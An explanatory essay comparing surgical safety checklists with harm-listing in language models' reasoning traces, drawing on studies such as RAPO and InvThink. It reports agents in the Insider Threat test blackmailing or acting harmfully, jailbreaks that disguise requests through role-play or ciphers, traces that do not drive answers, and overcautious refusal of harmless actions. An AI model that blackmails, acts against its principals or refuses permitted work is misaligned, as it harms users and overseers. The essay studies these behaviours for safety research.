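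Surgical staff also sometimes fill in a required checklist with little discussion, or leave it blank. *A qualitative study comparing experiences of the surgical safety checklist in hospitals* describes a nurse in a low-income country who filled in the form during an operation and put it on top of a cupboard, speaking only to one of the junior surgeons. *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* reports that staff at a neurosurgical centre in Nepal left the form blank in 38% of emergency operations.

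A developer who counts how many reasoning traces contain a harm list is in much the same position as Ontario's ministry. The share can easily reach 100%, because training can make a model write the list every time. But the list may not affect the answer, and Ri and colleagues found that most of the visible deliberation in their models' traces had no detectable effect on it.

The third possible explanation, that Ontario's patients were too safe to benefit, explains little of the difference. Ontario's death rate before the checklist was already lower than the eight hospitals' rate afterwards, but 61% of its operations were day surgery, compared with about 10% in the eight hospitals. The risk of death fell from 1.71% to 1.58% among Ontario's inpatients and from 4.51% to 4.12% among its emergency patients. Neither fall was statistically significant, although both groups had plenty of room for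 improvement.

### Rules with training behind them

Scotland also required the checklist but did more to help hospitals use it, with staff training and charts in theatres showing how often each team completed it. Ramsay, Haynes and colleagues, in *Reducing Surgical Mortality in Scotland*, found that the death rate among surgical patients fell from 0.76% in 2000 to 0.46% in 2014. If the trend from before the checklist had continued, the 2014 rate would have been 0.72%. The fall was steepest from 2008 to 2010, when hospitals were adopting the checklist, and patients who had no operation saw no similar improvement. But the checklist was part of a wider safety programme, so Ramsay and colleagues accept that they can't show it caused the fall.

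South Carolina's programme was voluntary. Deaths fell from 3.38% to 2.84% in the 14 hospitals that completed it and rose from 3.5% to 3.71% in the other 44, Infection Control Today reports. The programme had twelve steps, according to Harvard's *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post-surgical deaths*, and hospitals that volunteered and finished them all were probably improving in other ways too. Supporters of the checklist were also involved in both favourable results. Haynes co-wrote the Scottish study, and his organisation, Ariadne Labs, took part in the South Carolina project.

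Reviews of the whole literature are cautious. *Safety of surgery* (González Mariño, 2024) assessed three meta-analyses. All three linked the surgical checklist to fewer deaths and complications, but the review rated confidence in each as critically low. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found that the checklist did not consistently reduce adverse events after surgery.

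The checklist probably does some good when hospitals train staff to use it, and Scotland's results suggest that this holds even when the checklist is mandatory. A rule without training seems to achieve much less. For a language model, the rule alone would be a line in the prompt requiring a list, and the equivalent of Scotland's approach would be training that rewards the model for acting on the list.

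### Steps to complete and dangers to weigh

Most items on the WHO checklist are things to do or confirm, such as a working pulse oximeter, antibiotics given within the last hour, and a complete sponge count. Somebody in the room can check each of these, and many of the steps protect the patient directly. Once the team has confirmed an item, they can stop worrying about it and go ahead with the operation.

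A model can't confirm or complete a harm-list item such as "the user may be planning to poison a child", so the item stays in the trace as a reason to refuse. Harm listing is therefore much closer to a list of possible diagnoses than to a surgical checklist, and a developer shouldn't expect it to match the results of checklists in surgery.

A few of the surgical items do concern dangers. Before the anaesthetic, for example, the team considers whether the patient could lose half a litre of blood or more. If so, they confirm that suitable intravenous lines and fluids are ready. The item connects a danger to an action, as the mitigations in Kim and colleagues' method do.

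A developer could treat the parent's question about paracetamol the same way. The danger of repeated doses would become "state the daily limit", and the danger of a second medicine would become "warn about combined products". A second model could then check whether the reply includes both, which is much easier than checking whether the first model weighed a danger properly. However, someone has to work out the steps in advance. Surgical teams repeat the same steps in almost every operation, but a chatbot gets many requests that nobody has planned for.

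### What a list costs a model

Staff interviewed by Gagliardi and colleagues complained of delays and extra work, and one surgeon said the paperwork had "taken away from patient care". Similarly, a required list makes a model use more tokens, take longer to respond and produce a more cluttered trace.

Harm lists cost little to generate. A brief one might take about 200 tokens, slightly more than the average trace that In and colleagues used for training. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, lists for a million requests would cost $2,000. If listing stopped 20 harmful answers in every 10,000 requests, as in the earlier example, that would be $1 per harmful answer stopped. Refusing about 25 harmless requests for every harmful one stopped would be a far bigger drawback.

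The wait is more noticeable. At 50 tokens a second, also an invented figure, a 200-token list delays the answer by four seconds, and a 1,000-token trace, about the average in SafeChain, would delay it by 20. A parent with a sick child might accept the wait, but somebody asking for a synonym would not.

Training happens only once. Generating the harm lists for *InvThink* took 7.8 days, and Kim and colleagues then used 45 hours of GPU time for reinforcement learning. That is a small amount of computing for a company that serves millions of users.

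The effect of clutter is harder to measure. Safety reasoning might distract a model from its task, and tests of a method called RAPO show some sign of this. After RAPO training, Qwen3-8B's score on a set of hard exam questions fell from 63.0% to 60.3%. But it also fell to 61.6% when the researchers rewarded only the model's answers, so the safety reasoning can account for at most about half of the loss.

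Lists would also make traces harder to monitor, because a developer searching for signs of trouble would find mentions of poisoners and overdoses in the traces of ordinary medical questions. Nobody seems to have measured how much this matters.

### Hard cases

If lists help mostly with difficult requests, a developer could avoid most of these drawbacks by requiring lists only for those requests. Medicine offers some support for this premise. AHRQ thinks checklists probably help more in complex cases, and Japanese students did worse on easy cases after reading a checklist. Ontario's emergency patients are a partial counterexample, since their operations were riskier than most and the checklist made no clear difference.

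*RAPO* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, harmful requests at three levels of complexity and measured how much of its reasoning trace dealt with safety at each level.

| Harmful request | Tokens in trace | Share about safety when the model refused | Share about safety when it complied | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 371 | 55.1% | 27.2% | 9% |
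| Indirect, such as role-play | 712 | 41.9% | 18.7% | 36% |
| Complex, such as code or ciphers | 1,096 | 24.8% | 6.4% | 58% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that the model needs more safety reasoning for complex requests and fails to produce it. They support this with a simplified mathematical model, in which a prompt is the average of one harmful concept, c₀, and k innocent ones wrapped around it:

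x₀ = (c₀ + c₁ + … + cₖ) / (k + 1).

More wrapping makes the harmful part a smaller share of the average. Under their assumptions, the number of safety steps the model needs in order to refuse grows at least in proportion to k. If an attacker doubles the wrapping, the model therefore needs about twice as much safety reasoning to refuse.

The measurements are weaker evidence than they look, because a low share of safety reasoning could be a result of complying rather than a cause. Once a model has decided to comply, it works out the answer in the trace, and that added text lowers the share about safety. The total amount of safety reasoning also changed much less than the share did. If traces were about equally long whether the model refused or complied, it wrote roughly 200 tokens about safety for explicit requests, 240 for indirect ones and 150 for complex ones.

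"Hard" also means different things in the two fields. A hard medical case involves a rare or confusing illness that nobody designed to mislead the doctor. Most hard requests in safety tests are deliberately disguised, and a model that sees through the disguise may easily identify the request as harmful. The parent's question is hard in the medical sense. It is plainly worded, but a good answer depends on remembering a danger the question doesn't mention.

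### Matching the reasoning to the request

RAPO trains a model to adjust its safety reasoning to the request. In the first stage, the model learns to begin each trace with a separate paragraph about safety, which is more detailed for more complex requests. Half of the 800 training prompts are harmful and half are harmless, so that the model doesn't learn to write the paragraph only when a request looks harmful.

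Reinforcement learning follows, with a reward that has two parts:

A = R(safety paragraph) + G(answer).

A judge model sets R by rating how complex the request is and whether the paragraph suits it. A paragraph with the right amount of detail scores 1, one that is too shallow or too long scores 0, and one unrelated to safety scores −1. G is 1 if the model refuses a harmful request or helps with a harmless one, and −1 otherwise.

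For the parent's question, a short, sensible paragraph followed by a helpful answer would get a reward of 2. A long essay on poisoners followed by the same answer would get 1, and the same essay followed by a refusal would get −1. The reward therefore discourages both overlong lists and needless refusals.

The second part of the reward, which scores the answer, appears to account for most of the improvement. After the first stage, Qwen3-1.7B complied with 36.1% of a set of jailbreaks. Rewarding only the safety paragraph lowered this to 34.4%, rewarding only the answer lowered it to 22.3%, and rewarding both lowered it to 15.8%. So matching the reasoning to the request helps, but mainly when training also rewards the right decision. This fits the surgical evidence, in which completing the form made little difference unless the team acted on it.

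The matching was also far from complete. In the last round of training, the judge still rated 76% of Qwen3-1.7B's paragraphs and 54% of Qwen3-8B's as too shallow. For a third, small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, it rated 78% as adequate. Each model's judge was its own untrained version, so the third model's better result may come from a more lenient judge instead of better reasoning.

A bigger problem is that RAPO matches the amount of reasoning to a request's complexity rather than its danger. A blunt request for nerve agent instructions counts as simple and gets a short paragraph, which is fine because the model needs little thought to refuse it. But a plainly worded question about children's doses also counts as simple, and a short paragraph may well miss the danger of repeated doses. To avoid such mistakes, a developer would have to set the amount of reasoning by how much harm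 a wrong answer could do. RAPO's mixed results in Ri and colleagues' tests are another reason not to rely on it yet.

### Less capable judges

Some studies have found that checklists help novices more than experts, according to AHRQ. The surgical results fit this pattern if hospitals with fewer safety routines count as novices. In the 2009 study, complications fell from 11.7% to 6.8% at the four hospitals in poorer countries and from 10.3% to 7.1% at the four in richer ones. The checklist included preventive antibiotics, which all four hospitals in richer countries, but only one in the poorer countries, had routinely given in the operating theatre before the study.

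With models, the pattern is partly reversed. The gain from *InvThink*'s harm-listing prompt grew with model size in the Gemma 3 family, though its advantage over a simple reminder didn't grow with size in the two Qwen families. The strongest OpenAI models gained almost nothing from the prompt.

The disagreement probably arises because a surgical checklist supplies the steps, while an instruction to list harms relies on what the model has already learned. The checklist therefore helps most where people don't know the steps or don't follow them. A small model may not have learned about the danger of repeated doses of paracetamol, and telling it to list harms won't change that. A medium-sized model may have learned about the danger but mention it only when prompted. The largest models may take it into account anyway, which would explain why the prompt did so little for them.

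If this is right, small models need ready-made lists of harms, and prompting a model to write its own list helps mid-sized models most. A researcher could test this by giving models of several sizes either an instruction to list harms or a list that a stronger model wrote for the same request. The advantage of the ready-made list should shrink as the models get larger.

### Actions that can't be undone

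Surgical teams go through the WHO checklist before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the theatre. Each check comes just before a step that makes mistakes harder to correct. No trial seems to have compared this timing with any other, so it rests more on common sense than on evidence.

Agents face similar moments when they delete files, send messages or pay bills. The main evidence on whether considering harms first makes agents safer is Kim and colleagues' Insider Threat test, in which the harm-listing prompt made blackmail and other harmful acts less common. Other kinds of reasoning didn't help. The three small models did something harmful in 4% to 7% of trials with no instruction, 5% to 10% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and 7% to 12% with a prompt to explore several lines of reasoning. Larger models that reason before answering were more prone to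 blackmail than those that don't.

Extra thinking alone doesn't make an agent safer, and it may help the agent plan something harmful. Thinking specifically about harm does seem to help, but the test counts only harmful actions, so an agent too cautious to send an ordinary email would get a perfect score. A fairer test would include harmless actions that are just as hard to undo, such as paying a correct invoice, and count how often the agent refused to take them.

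People and models improve for different reasons. Surgical teams mostly mean well but forget things, whereas the agents in Insider Threat choose to do something harmful. An agent that deletes the wrong folder by mistake is more like the surgical team, and researchers have done little testing of harm listing on such mistakes.

For those mistakes, a list of steps would probably work better than a list of harms. Before deleting a company's old customer records, an agent could confirm that a backup exists, count the records and check that the person who asked is allowed to delete them. The agent can look these things up, unlike a chatbot that has only one message to go on. The doctors who benefited from Sibbald's heart-examination checklist could similarly go back to the patient.

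Requiring a list only before irreversible steps would also add few tokens. If a task takes 200 steps and three are irreversible, a 200-token list before each of those three adds 600 tokens, compared with 40,000 for a list before every step. The developer can attach the requirement to particular tools, such as those that delete data or make payments, so the agent never has to judge which steps are risky.
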